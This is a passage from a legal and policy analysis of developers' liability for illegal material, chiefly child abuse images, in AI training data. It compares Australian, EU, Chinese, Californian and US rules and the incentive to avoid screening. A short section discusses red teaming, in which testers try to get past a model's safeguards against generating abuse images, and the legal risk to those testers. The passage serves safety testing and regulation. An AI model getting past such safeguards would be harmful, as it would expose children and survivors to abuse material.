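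Neither ruling is final. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the point about infringing copies, and OpenAI has challenged the Munich judgment.

### Paying for works and paying for abuse images

The Anthropic settlement is the best evidence so far of how strict liability for training data works in practice. The authors didn't have to prove that Anthropic had been careless or that they had lost money. The pirate libraries had catalogues, so lawyers could match the files to registered books and cover them all in a single class action. Anthropic was also rich enough to pay. Few victims of other illegal training data have any of these advantages. Even authors received nothing if they hadn't registered their books in time, although Anthropic had infringed their rights in the same way.

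The threat of damages didn't prevent the copying. Anthropic downloaded its pirated library in 2021 and 2022, paid for it years later and kept its models. In effect, the damages became a late and expensive licence fee. For books, this is tolerable, since most owners would have sold permission at some price. It also gives other developers a reason to pay in advance. In a Bloomberg Government commentary, *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe argues that licensing is becoming safer than litigation and points to OpenAI's agreements with publishers such as Axel Springer and News Corp.

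In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between things that others may take only with the owner's consent, things they may take if they pay compensation, and things that nobody may sell at all. Copyright formally requires consent, but the settlement shows how easily it can turn into a rule that lets developers take works if they pay. Images of child abuse belong in the third category, and nobody can license them. The fixed sum that victims can claim under Masha's Law happens to equal the statutory maximum for wilfully copying one song. If developers came to regard such damages as a cost of gathering data, the law would have failed, even if every victim were paid.

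The law on abuse images has no equivalent of fair use. An American court may excuse the copying of a book because the model trained on it is useful and does little harm to the book's sales. The usefulness of a model is not a defense for a developer charged with knowingly possessing an abuse image.

A pirate library is much easier to avoid than every abuse image on the web. Anthropic could have avoided Library Genesis by not downloading it, so heavy damages for using such a source can change what developers do. Strict liability for abuse images can make a developer search harder or collect less, but it can't make the developer find them all, because they are scattered thinly through ordinary web data.

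## Which rules already require developers to check their data?

Most of the law described so far applies once a developer has copied something illegal. A few governments have begun to regulate what developers do beforehand. Australia requires some AI services to be able to detect CSAM in their training data, and China expects developers to test a data source before they use it. The EU bans certain systems that can generate abuse images, and data cleaning is one possible safeguard. It also makes developers publish a summary of their data, as California does. The United States has no federal duty to screen training data, and the proposed PROACTIV AI Data Act would only encourage screening.

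### Australia's duty to detect

The most explicit duty is in Australia's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). Under section 22(3)(g), a "high impact" generative AI service must have systems "able to detect automatically and take appropriate action" on CSAM in training data, users' prompts and outputs. The standard is binding, took effect on 22 December 2024 and applies to services offered to people in Australia, wherever the provider is based. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, wrote it after deciding that a draft code from industry associations didn't protect the public well enough.

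A service is "high impact" if people could use it to generate hardcore pornography or material that Australia refuses to classify, which includes CSAM, unless its controls make that risk "immaterial". eSafety's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) explains that the consequences are almost always serious, so the risk is immaterial only if such output is very unlikely. A company whose filters block abusive output almost perfectly therefore has no duty under section 22(3)(g) to check its training data, even if it has never done so. The guidance partly addresses this gap by recommending matching tools and classifiers at all three stages, including training data. It also warns that even general-purpose services that forbid such material usually carry some risk, so most large image generators probably fall within the category.

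The duty in section 22(3)(g) covers all CSAM, including written descriptions of abuse, whether or not it is in a database. Another section of the standard deals with "known" CSAM, meaning images that a recognised organisation has verified and added to a shared database such as NCMEC's. A provider that only matches hashes therefore can't detect everything section 22(3)(g) covers. But the standard sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't specify which lists or classifiers to use, or how much of the data to scan. Section 22 also doesn't mention models that developers had already trained when the standard took effect.

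Under section 11, whether an action is "appropriate" depends on how far it would improve online safety for Australians, whether it is proportionate to the risk to users from material they can reach through the service, and the service's scale and reach. This test suits prompts and outputs better than training data. Users can't open a photograph in a training set, so it endangers them only through its effect on what the model generates, and that effect may be small. The test gives little weight to the harm done to the person in the photograph when a developer copies it again. eSafety would surely expect a provider to delete an abuse image it had found, but it is less clear how hard the provider has to look for such images.

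The standard may also not require the company that holds the training data to screen it. A developer that supplies its model only to other businesses can count as an "enterprise" service, which must do little more than give eSafety documents on request and notify it of certain changes. A business that builds a public image app on that model has the full duty but usually no access to the training data. According to a note to section 22, some providers lack visibility or control of their models and must rely on other measures.

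Model hubs have lighter duties and don't have to check the data behind each model. Their terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps against the use of their models to generate child exploitation material, and hubs must act when they learn of a breach. Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about compliance. eSafety announced in November 2025 that the company risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to enforce them.

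So far, eSafety has not publicly enforced the part about training data. According to its announcement, in September 2025 it issued a formal warning to a British company that ran two of the most visited "nudify" websites, which Australians had used to make sexual images of schoolchildren. eSafety's *Formal warning* (2025) cites section 22(3)(g), but only for failing to detect abuse material in outputs. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, with entries up to 6 November 2026, lists no other action under this standard.

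eSafety can require a provider to report on its compliance, which could reveal whether a developer with a secret dataset checks it at all. The guidance leaves providers to demonstrate that they comply, but promises to give significant weight to good faith and reasonable efforts. In practice this is a due diligence standard. A provider whose tools miss an unlisted photograph is unlikely to face a penalty, while one that never installed any tools has little to say in its defence.

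### The EU's ban on systems that generate abuse images

A new prohibition in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that day. Article 5(1)(bb) bans supplying or using an AI system that produces CSAM, whether from scratch or by altering existing pictures. A neighbouring provision covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented.

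Article 5(1a), reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows a ban that, read alone, would cover almost every capable image generator. The ban always covers systems meant to produce such material. It covers any other system only if the system's design, training or capabilities make abusive output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct misuse. INHOPE, the international network of reporting hotlines, stresses in its explanation *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that this is not a blanket ban on image generators.

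The article doesn't define "reproducible". A single abusive image that nobody can produce again probably doesn't meet the test. The model in the earlier causation example, which produced abusive images for 60 of a thousand test prompts, probably would, because a user would need only about 17 attempts on average. Contaminated training data could help an authority show that the output was foreseeable, since the article expressly mentions training. But a developer with clean data can still meet this condition, since models can combine what they learn from lawful pictures.

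Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, gives examples of safeguards. Data cleaning comes first, followed by methods such as training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse by users. The recital says that safeguards "could include" these, so a developer may leave out data cleaning if its other measures work well enough. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent abusive output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself, which is binding, uses the stronger phrase "reliably prevent".

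The state of the art is a demanding standard because it can move ahead of ordinary practice. Hash matching alone might therefore fall short even if most developers did nothing more. OpenAI's release of a free classifier in November 2026 may have raised the standard within weeks of the ban taking effect, since even a small developer can now look for images that aren't on hash lists. But safeguards need only be reasonable for the particular system, and the recital allows for differences in how providers release their systems, including as open source.

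The ban applies to those who provide or use AI systems. A dataset publisher does neither merely by releasing a list of links, so it has no duty under this article even if others train image generators on the list. A user breaks the ban only by trying to produce the forbidden material.

National authorities enforce the ban, but the EU's AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as those embedded in very large platforms. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, developers can only estimate how much abusive output is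 too much.

### European rules on sources and disclosure

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the main public datasets they used, describe the data they scraped, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer. The template also has a field where developers describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, for example with blocklists or classifiers.

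A developer can fill in that field without giving a detection rate, the number of images it removed or the names of the hash lists it used. "We apply industry-standard filters" might be enough. The list of domains would rarely include the forum with the abuse photograph, because a small site that supplied a few thousand pictures wouldn't reach the top 10%. But if a company wrote that it matched hashes and its logs show that it didn't, the summary would give a claimant good evidence against it in a later dispute.

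The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025. Under a recital to the original AI Act, the office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance, so it will mostly check whether the summary exists and is complete.

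Article 53 also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out what the policy should contain. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls, to obey machine-readable reservations of rights, and to keep their crawlers away from sites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The last promise would rule out many well-known pirate libraries, but a crawler could still pick up a pirated novel from a blog. Checking a web address against an official list takes little work, and an authority can easily verify from the crawler's records whether the developer did so.

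The code is weaker on data that someone else collected. An earlier draft would have committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to find out how the publishers of third-party datasets had gathered their material, but the final version dropped this. The code therefore gives developers no specific steps for checking a collection like Books3. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with Article 53.

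For personal data, the duty to check comes from the GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more than they need. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation on 7 July, applies this to private companies that scrape the web for training data or pay others to do so. The EDPB suggests that developers set precise criteria for what to collect and block sites that by their nature contain certain kinds of personal data or that clearly object to scraping. After collection, developers could run filters that recognise data by its format, such as phone numbers or email addresses. These filters can't recognise an ordinary family photo, so leaving out whole sites is likely to protect children's privacy better than filtering item by item. The suggestions aren't compulsory, but a developer that ignored them all would struggle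 to show that it had collected only what it needed. Serious breaches of the GDPR's principles carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

### China's test for data sources

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data "from lawful sources", to respect intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal basis for personal information. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there.

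A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these general duties into a procedure. It took effect in November 2025 and builds on a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample and should not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After collection, the developer checks the data again and should not train on data from that source if the share is above 5%.

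The 5% limit is far too high to catch rare material. Abuse material alone would not have put NudeNet over the limit, even if there had been fifty times as much as the Canadian Centre found. The limit is meant for a broad mix of content, which the 2024 document counts together, from incitement to subvert the state to pornography and misleading headlines. A website could therefore pass the test with thousands of abuse images on it, or fail because of its headlines.

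A developer must still remove illegal items from a source that passes the test. The 2024 document also requires it to filter all its data, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks, and then to verify the result with samples. Reviewers check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable. Automated tools check a sample of at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be acceptable.

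If *p* is the share of abuse images and *n* the size of the sample, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Roughly one in 2.6 million LAION-5B entries is a known abuse link, so a sample of 4,000 would have only about a 0.15% chance of containing one. A sample of the same size from NudeNet would have about a 98% chance, and would typically contain four. But the reviewers could accept up to 160 bad items in 4,000, so neither dataset would fail because of its abuse images. The automated check is more useful for finding them. A tenth of LAION-5B is about 580 million entries, which would contain about 220 of the 2,236 links that LAION later removed. A developer that found them would have good reason to scan the rest, although the dataset could still pass with more than 11 million bad entries in that sample.

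The Chinese rules are better at making developers document where their data came from. Under the 2024 document, developers need a licence for open datasets, a contract for data they buy and collection records for data they gather themselves. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann found that many datasets lack these records, which would help much more than random samples in tracing pirated works and unlawfully used personal data. Developers must also respect a site's refusal of crawlers.

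The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but it carries more weight in practice. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who have used the 2024 document to judge applications. A developer therefore has to show its checks before launch, whereas Australian and European authorities usually ask afterwards. Under the interim measures, a provider must also explain the source, size and type of its training data if an inspector asks. The authorities can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend the service and apply penalties from other laws.

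### Disclosure in California and voluntary promises

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of its training data. The requirement also covers systems released since 2022. The summary must address twelve items, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. Another item is whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.

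Under California's AB 2013, a developer that did no cleaning complies by saying so. The law doesn't mention illegal content, define "high-level" or set its own penalty, so the state's attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition. xAI sued to block AB 2013 shortly before it took effect, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. The lawsuit suggests that even a general summary may be useful to outsiders, though a survivor can't learn from one whether her photograph was in the data.

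The most ambitious promises are voluntary. In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI, committed to Safety by Design principles drawn up by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised to detect and remove CSAM from their training data and to report confirmed cases. They also promised to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. None of the laws described here expressly covers that combination, although it may contribute more to abusive output than the few illegal images in a dataset do. The promise to "address" the risk is vague, and could mean anything from removing all depictions of children to only documenting the problem.

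In September 2024, Common Crawl and several AI companies promised the White House that they would source data responsibly and protect it from image-based sexual abuse. Common Crawl's promise matters because many datasets start with its archive. It did not join the other companies' promise to remove nude images from training data where appropriate.

Nobody can fine a company merely for breaking such a promise, and no regulator audits compliance. Amazon has said what it found, but Meta, which made the same promise, has not. Voluntary principles can still acquire legal force. eSafety's guidance refers providers to the Safety by Design report for suitable precautions, so a promise made in the United States can influence what counts as appropriate in Australia. An American court deciding a negligence case could also treat the principles as evidence of what a careful developer does, even if the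 defendant never signed them.

### Clean data or safe outputs

Suppose one developer checks all its data against several hash lists and with a good classifier, but doesn't filter what its service generates, so users can easily make abuse images. Another developer never checks its data, which contain 2,000 abuse images, but its filters stop almost all abusive output. Each has neglected one of the two safeguards, and the rules treat them quite differently.

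| Rule | Checked data, abusive outputs | Unchecked data, safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | In breach | Probably exempt, because the risk is immaterial |
| EU ban | Probably in breach | No breach |
| EU summary and AB 2013 | No breach if it publishes | No breach if it publishes |
| Chinese standard | Fails the tests of outputs | Fails to filter its data |
| Safety by Design | Breaks its promise on outputs | Breaks its promise on data |

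Only the Chinese standard and the voluntary principles clearly count against the second developer. Australia's duty to screen data applies only to services whose output controls leave a real risk. The European ban explicitly covers outputs. Data cleaning helps a developer comply with it but is neither necessary nor enough.

Output controls protect anyone whose picture a user might turn into an abuse image, including people who were never in the training data. They don't help a survivor whose photograph the developer has copied and stored, for whom screening before training is the only useful precaution. Output duties also work poorly for pirated works and personal data, because the main complaint is often that the developer took the material at all.

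Each duty also needs a different kind of check. An authority can test a public service without seeing its data, though testing for abuse images needs legal permission. To check screening, it must see the dataset or the developer's logs. Large fines under the EU ban can't replace that access, because a developer can avoid them with good output filters alone and so has little reason to look at its data. The fines would be large enough to make proper screening worthwhile if avoiding them required it. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. In the earlier worked example, where victims traced one harm in ten, an expected fine of a little over 2 million was enough. Ignoring currency differences, that equals a chance of about one in 350 of paying the maximum.

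## Do current laws discourage developers from looking?

US law partly discourages developers from looking. Federal law requires online services to report child abuse images they know about, but doesn't require anyone to search for them. A company that searches its training data may therefore take on duties and legal risks it would avoid by not looking.

### What a search sets in motion

Section 2258A of the U.S. federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a "provider" with "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces a fine of up to $600,000 the first time and $850,000 after that. For providers with at least 100 million monthly users, the limits are $850,000 and $1 million. But the section doesn't require a provider to "affirmatively search,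 screen, or scan" for anything.

Suppose a developer has downloaded five billion images and is deciding whether to run hash matching on them. Until it does, it knows only that some are probably illegal, which gives it nothing specific to report and is probably not enough to convict it of knowing possession. Once a file matches a verified list, the developer knows that file is illegal. It must report the file, and keeping it for its own purposes could be a crime. It must also preserve the contents of the report for a year, in a secure place that few employees can access. If it has already trained a model on the images, its logs now show that the model learned from an abuse image, and a survivor who sues can ask for those logs.

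Section 2258B of the U.S. Code (2022) protects providers from civil claims and criminal charges that arise from their reporting and preservation duties, except in cases of malice or other serious misconduct. But it doesn't mention searching, and it doesn't cover the earlier gathering of the images, so a survivor can still sue over copying that a report reveals.

A developer can avoid much of this by never finding out what it has deleted. Suppose it discards everything a loosely set classifier flags, without anyone looking at the images. In the earlier example, only 8% of these flags were correct, so the developer could plausibly argue that it never had actual knowledge of any particular image. Its training data would be cleaner, but nobody would tell NCMEC, and the photograph would stay on the forum.

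### Who counts as a provider

These rules apply only to electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which the U.S. Code defines as offering the public "computer storage or processing services". A company that runs a public chatbot or image generator very likely qualifies, and so does a model hub, which stores its users' files. Section 2258A does not limit the duty to material that came from users, so the duty seems to also cover what such a company finds in its training data.

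A dataset publisher probably isn't a provider. LAION, for example, offered the public a file to download, not storage or processing. A developer that trains a model privately and uploads the weights to someone else's hub is in a similar position. Neither would have to report illegal images it found, and neither would have immunity if it did. The main protection for either would be the defence for people with fewer than three images. A publisher that found and reported a thousand would be over that limit, and would in effect be confessing to prosecutors. It is hard to imagine a prosecutor wanting to use that confession, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the publisher not to look.

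Publishers may also have trouble obtaining hash lists. 18 U.S.C. § 2258C lets NCMEC give providers hashes from CyberTipline reports for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of stopping online child sexual exploitation. Filtering a training set arguably fits that purpose. NCMEC may also give these hashes to law enforcement agencies, but the section doesn't mention dataset publishers or researchers. Publishers and researchers can instead try a matching service such as PhotoDNA, as Thiel did, or foreign hotlines, as LAION did. If Congress made matching against NCMEC's list part of due diligence, it would first have to ensure that everyone with that duty could get the list.

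### The value of not knowing

Courts limit the benefit of ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that this was wilful blindness, which requires more than recklessness, because the company strongly suspected the truth and took deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

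A developer that has read Thiel's report surely believes that an unscreened web-scale dataset contains abuse images. But never buying a scanning tool is hardly a deliberate action, whereas cancelling a planned scan because the lawyers fear the results is much closer to one. A developer that starts to look and then stops therefore faces more risk under the doctrine than one that never thought about it.

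In the earlier example of four screening options, the developer's incentive to look depends heavily on the liability standard. Under a pure knowledge standard, a developer that never looks owes no damages, so spending 3 million on hash matching, classifiers and review only makes it worse off. Under strict liability, it owes damages whether it knows or not, and if victims trace all the harm, the same screening saves it 6 million after costs. Under negligence, failing to look is the breach, and screening saves 7 million. Under either of these two standards, the developer would be put off only if the new duties and risks that come with knowledge cost more than screening saves. Most of the discouragement therefore comes from making liability depend on knowledge.

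British law gives developers less reason to avoid looking than US law does, because a developer that has screened its data has better evidence that it had no cause to suspect a file. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts don't lose their safe harbour merely because they search voluntarily and in good faith. Even US law doesn't deter every developer. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have all scanned their training data and reported what they found, though all three have large legal departments and are almost certainly providers.

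### When a private search becomes the state's

Congress could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring developers to screen their data, but this might make some offenders harder to convict. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative. But if the government requires the search, the company may become the government's agent, and a court may exclude the evidence.

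In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), AOL had scanned a customer's emails, found abuse images and reported them. The Fourth Circuit federal appeals court held that AOL was not a government agent, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. The First Circuit reached a similar conclusion about Yahoo in *United States v. Cameron* (2012). The clause that excuses providers from searching therefore also helps prosecutors.

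The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search if the government strongly encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but didn't require. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted the results. The Court upheld the tests because it found them reasonable, as the Fourth Amendment requires.

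Courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open reported files. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit let a detective open files without a warrant after Google reported them for a hash match, because the match made it almost certain what they showed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant in a similar case because nobody at Google had looked at the files before reporting them.

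These cases all concerned private accounts. Training data from the public web is different. Defendants can object only to a search that invades their own privacy, and someone who posts a photograph on an open forum has little privacy in it. A duty to screen scraped data would therefore endanger few prosecutions of the people who posted the images. The danger would be much greater if the duty also covered private messages or files that customers upload to adapt a model.

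A developer prosecuted over its own dataset would have a better objection, because the compulsory search was of its own servers. Congress could avoid that dispute by barring prosecutors from using screening results against the developer that did the screening. This would also make developers less afraid of what they might find.

### Testing a finished model

A model trained on clean data may still be able to produce abuse images, so a careful developer would want to test it. One method is red teaming, in which testers act as malicious users and try to get past the safeguards. If they succeed, they may have made an illegal image. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that no federal rule protects companies or researchers who do this testing. Arkansas exempts it from its own law, but a tester there can still face federal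 charges. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the nonprofit would do more of this work if it knew which parts were legally risky. Anthropic said its in-house experts do test for child sexual exploitation material.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour for testers. The Justice Department could act sooner by promising not to prosecute them, as it did for good-faith computer security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. People who want abuse images might also claim to be testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors, which would make such claims easier to check. That limit would also exclude independent researchers, who may be the only people willing to test a model whose developer has no interest in safety.

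*Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a commentary on an article by Pfefferkorn in the New York Times, supports changing the law but expresses doubt that xAI much wants a safer model. The proposal is limited in this respect, because a safe harbour permits testing but gives an indifferent company no reason to do it.

Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) set out a "technology testing defence" for the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The defence covers child abuse images, intimate images shared without consent and extreme pornography. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the government intended to let technology companies and child safety charities test models before release. Four members of the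 House of Lords went further, proposing an amendment, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, to require online services to assess the risk of people using them to make abuse images.

The EU mostly leaves the legality of testing to its member states. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse allows them to provide a defence for scientific or similar work, and Germany exempts possession that serves only official or professional duties. It is unclear whether a company's testers could rely on that exemption. This is awkward for developers because the EU now bans systems that reproducibly generate abuse images, and they can hardly show that their safeguards work without testing them.

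### The PROACTIV AI Data Act

In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to encourage developers to screen their data.

Section 2 limits the bill to datasets that someone collected with automated crawlers or scrapers in order to train AI. Common Crawl's archive might not qualify, because people use it for many other purposes. Posts that a social network takes from its own servers might not qualify either. The bill covers AI developers and "data collectors", but only collectors that specialise in preparing large amounts of training data. LAION would probably count, but a student who builds a single dataset might not. Developers are covered only if they make their systems "commercially available, whether for profit or not", which leaves some doubt about models that people give away.

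Section 3 would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and regularly reporting abuse images. NIST would work with bodies including NCMEC and the Justice Department, and invite public comments. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes this as screening for "known" material. But the bill refers to "any child pornography", so NIST could recommend classifiers as well as hash matching.

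Section 4 would bar any "cause of action" against a developer or data collector for detecting, removing or reporting abuse images in accordance with the framework. The immunity has exceptions for intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness, gross negligence and the production of abuse images. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, so an ordinary mistake would not end the protection. The U.S. Congress was stricter in 2024 with NCMEC's contractors, who lose their immunity if they are merely negligent.

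A "cause of action" normally means a civil claim, whereas section 2258B also covers criminal charges. A dataset publisher that isn't a provider could therefore follow the framework exactly and still risk prosecution for possessing what it found. The bill doesn't protect gathering the images either. Cornyn promises in his press release that companies acting in good faith won't be punished for accidentally handling abuse images their crawlers pick up, but the protection in section 4 is narrower than that.

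Suppose a developer follows the framework, misses the survivor's photograph and trains on it. If she sues over the copying or possession, for example under Masha's Law, the bill should not stop her, because her claim isn't about anything the developer detected, removed or reported. If she sues in negligence and argues that the developer should have used more hash lists, it could reply that she is suing over its detection methods, which followed the framework. The bill's exceptions give this reply some support, because they apply to a developer that "failed to act" with gross negligence, which suggests the immunity would otherwise cover some omissions. But those words could also describe a developer that found an image and didn't remove it.

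The drafters should settle whether section 4 covers abuse images that developers miss, because that decides how much the section matters. If it covers them, it is a compliance defence and could help developers a great deal. If it doesn't, it mainly protects developers from lawsuits over finding and deleting abuse images, which hardly anyone brings.

The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2381 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A narrower bill passed the Senate in May 2026 and then went to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* describes the bill's immunity from civil claims and criminal charges for approved companies that store abuse images for the police. By contrast, a House Democrat has presented a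 draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Reports that nobody can use

Protecting developers that report can also produce too many reports. Under section 2258A, the details in a report are at the provider's "sole discretion", so a provider can leave out the picture, its hash and its web address. The section sets a heavy fine for deliberately failing to report and none for a mistaken report. If an automated report costs ten cents to send, a company that fears an $850,000 fine will send it even when the chance of that fine is one in eight million.

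Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, predicted that platforms would report all AI-generated abuse images, including constitutionally protected ones, and overload a system that already received over 30 million reports a year. Scanning training data can cause the same problem, as shown by Amazon's million reports, of which only 0.4% remained after review.

The PROACTIV bill could make matters worse, since its framework would have developers regularly report whatever they detect. But NIST could also use the framework to improve the reports, by asking developers to have a person confirm uncertain matches and to include the hash, web address and download date. Amazon eventually gave NCMEC addresses for the images it had verified, so this is not an unreasonable demand. If an image is still online, the address probably helps the survivor most, because a hotline can use it to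 get the image taken down.

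## How would each standard affect open and closed developers?

"Open" can describe a developer's data or its weights, and few developers publish both. LAION published its data, whereas most companies that release open-weight models keep their training data as secret as the makers of closed models do. A developer is easier to sue if it publishes its data, and its mistakes are harder to correct once its weights are public.

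The table compares a non-profit dataset publisher, a company that releases open-weight models but not its data, a closed-model company, and a model hub. Its entries are based on the assumption that victims must find the illegal material themselves and sue, and that no regulator inspects anyone's data.

| | Strict liability | Due diligence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit dataset publisher | Stops publishing, or publishes because it has nothing to lose | Can carry on if it can afford to screen and to prove it | Owes nothing until outsiders report illegal items, which they can easily find |
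| Open-weight company | Drops models that earn it little | Must do nearly all its checking before release | Gets warnings too late to recall the model |
| Closed-model company | Pays little while its data stay secret | Can skip screening with little risk of exposure | Gains by not looking, but can repair its model after a warning |
| Model hub | Accepts uploads only from companies that can cover its losses | Scans datasets and asks for records about models | Waits for complaints, much as it does now |

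### What each actor would do

The non-profit publisher is the easiest to catch because anyone can search its dataset. Under strict liability it would owe damages for every illegal item its filters missed, even though it earns nothing from the dataset. An organisation that wanted to survive would stop publishing. A group of students formed for a single release would have little to lose and might publish without screening. Due diligence lets an established publisher carry on, because proper screening frees it from damages. It still has to pay for the screening and, if someone sues, for lawyers to show that the screening was good enough. The knowledge standard costs the publisher nothing at first, but researchers who search its data will send it warnings that a developer with secret data never gets. After such a warning, LAION took its dataset down at once and spent eight months correcting it.

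An open-weight company can keep its training data secret, but anyone can run its model for as long as they like and look for memorised song lyrics, so some harms are easier to trace than with a closed model. Under strict liability, the company would owe damages for those harms as long as copies circulated, and would probably release only models that earned enough to cover the risk. Under due diligence, it would concentrate its effort on the time before release, when it can still change the model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) explains that after release, a developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than it would be with a hosted service. The knowledge standard therefore works badly for open models. A company that checks nothing and learns of an illegal image a year later can delete its own files and warn users, but the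 model stays in circulation. The company would be liable for the release itself only if it knew about the material beforehand, as the plaintiffs suing Stability AI allege that Stability did.

A closed-model company can usually pay damages but rarely has to, even under strict liability, because a survivor can seldom show that her photograph was in its training data. Under due diligence, she would need the company's logs to prove that it never ran hash matching. A company that does screen its data can easily afford to, and will have logs to show that it did. Under the knowledge standard, the cheapest policy is not to look. A closed developer could respond to a warning better than anyone else in the table, by retraining the model, filtering its outputs or withdrawing it, but hardly anyone outside the company is in a position to warn it.

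A model hub stores files that its users choose to upload. Australia's eSafety Commissioner (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" partly by users' ability to upload models, so a company that offers only its own models for download is not one. If strict liability cost a hub an expected two dollars per upload and each upload earned it fifty cents, the hub would reject uploads. It would still accept models from large companies that promised to cover its losses, but small developers would lose their main way of reaching users.

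Under a due diligence standard, a hub would be able to check an uploaded dataset by comparing its images with hash lists. It can't find a photograph in a model's weights, so for models it could only ask uploaders how they had screened their training data and refuse those who had no answer.

The knowledge standard is close to current law, and under it victims must wait for the hub to act. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that in May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image and video models, banned models made to imitate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

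### The audit gap

Outsiders can check training data only if the developer makes it open, and this affects developers' incentives to screen. In the earlier example of four screening options, proper screening costs $3 million and leaves $1 million of harm, while no screening leaves $10 million of harm. Suppose victims trace eight in ten of the harms caused by a developer with open data, but only one in ten of those caused by a developer with secret data, and each developer picks the option that is cheapest for it. These figures are again invented.

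| | Open data | Secret data |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Screens properly and pays 3.8 | Doesn't screen and pays 1 |
| Due diligence | Screens properly and pays 3 | Doesn't screen and pays 1 |
| Strict liability, if an inspector makes both screen | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Due diligence, if an inspector makes both screen | 3 | 3 |

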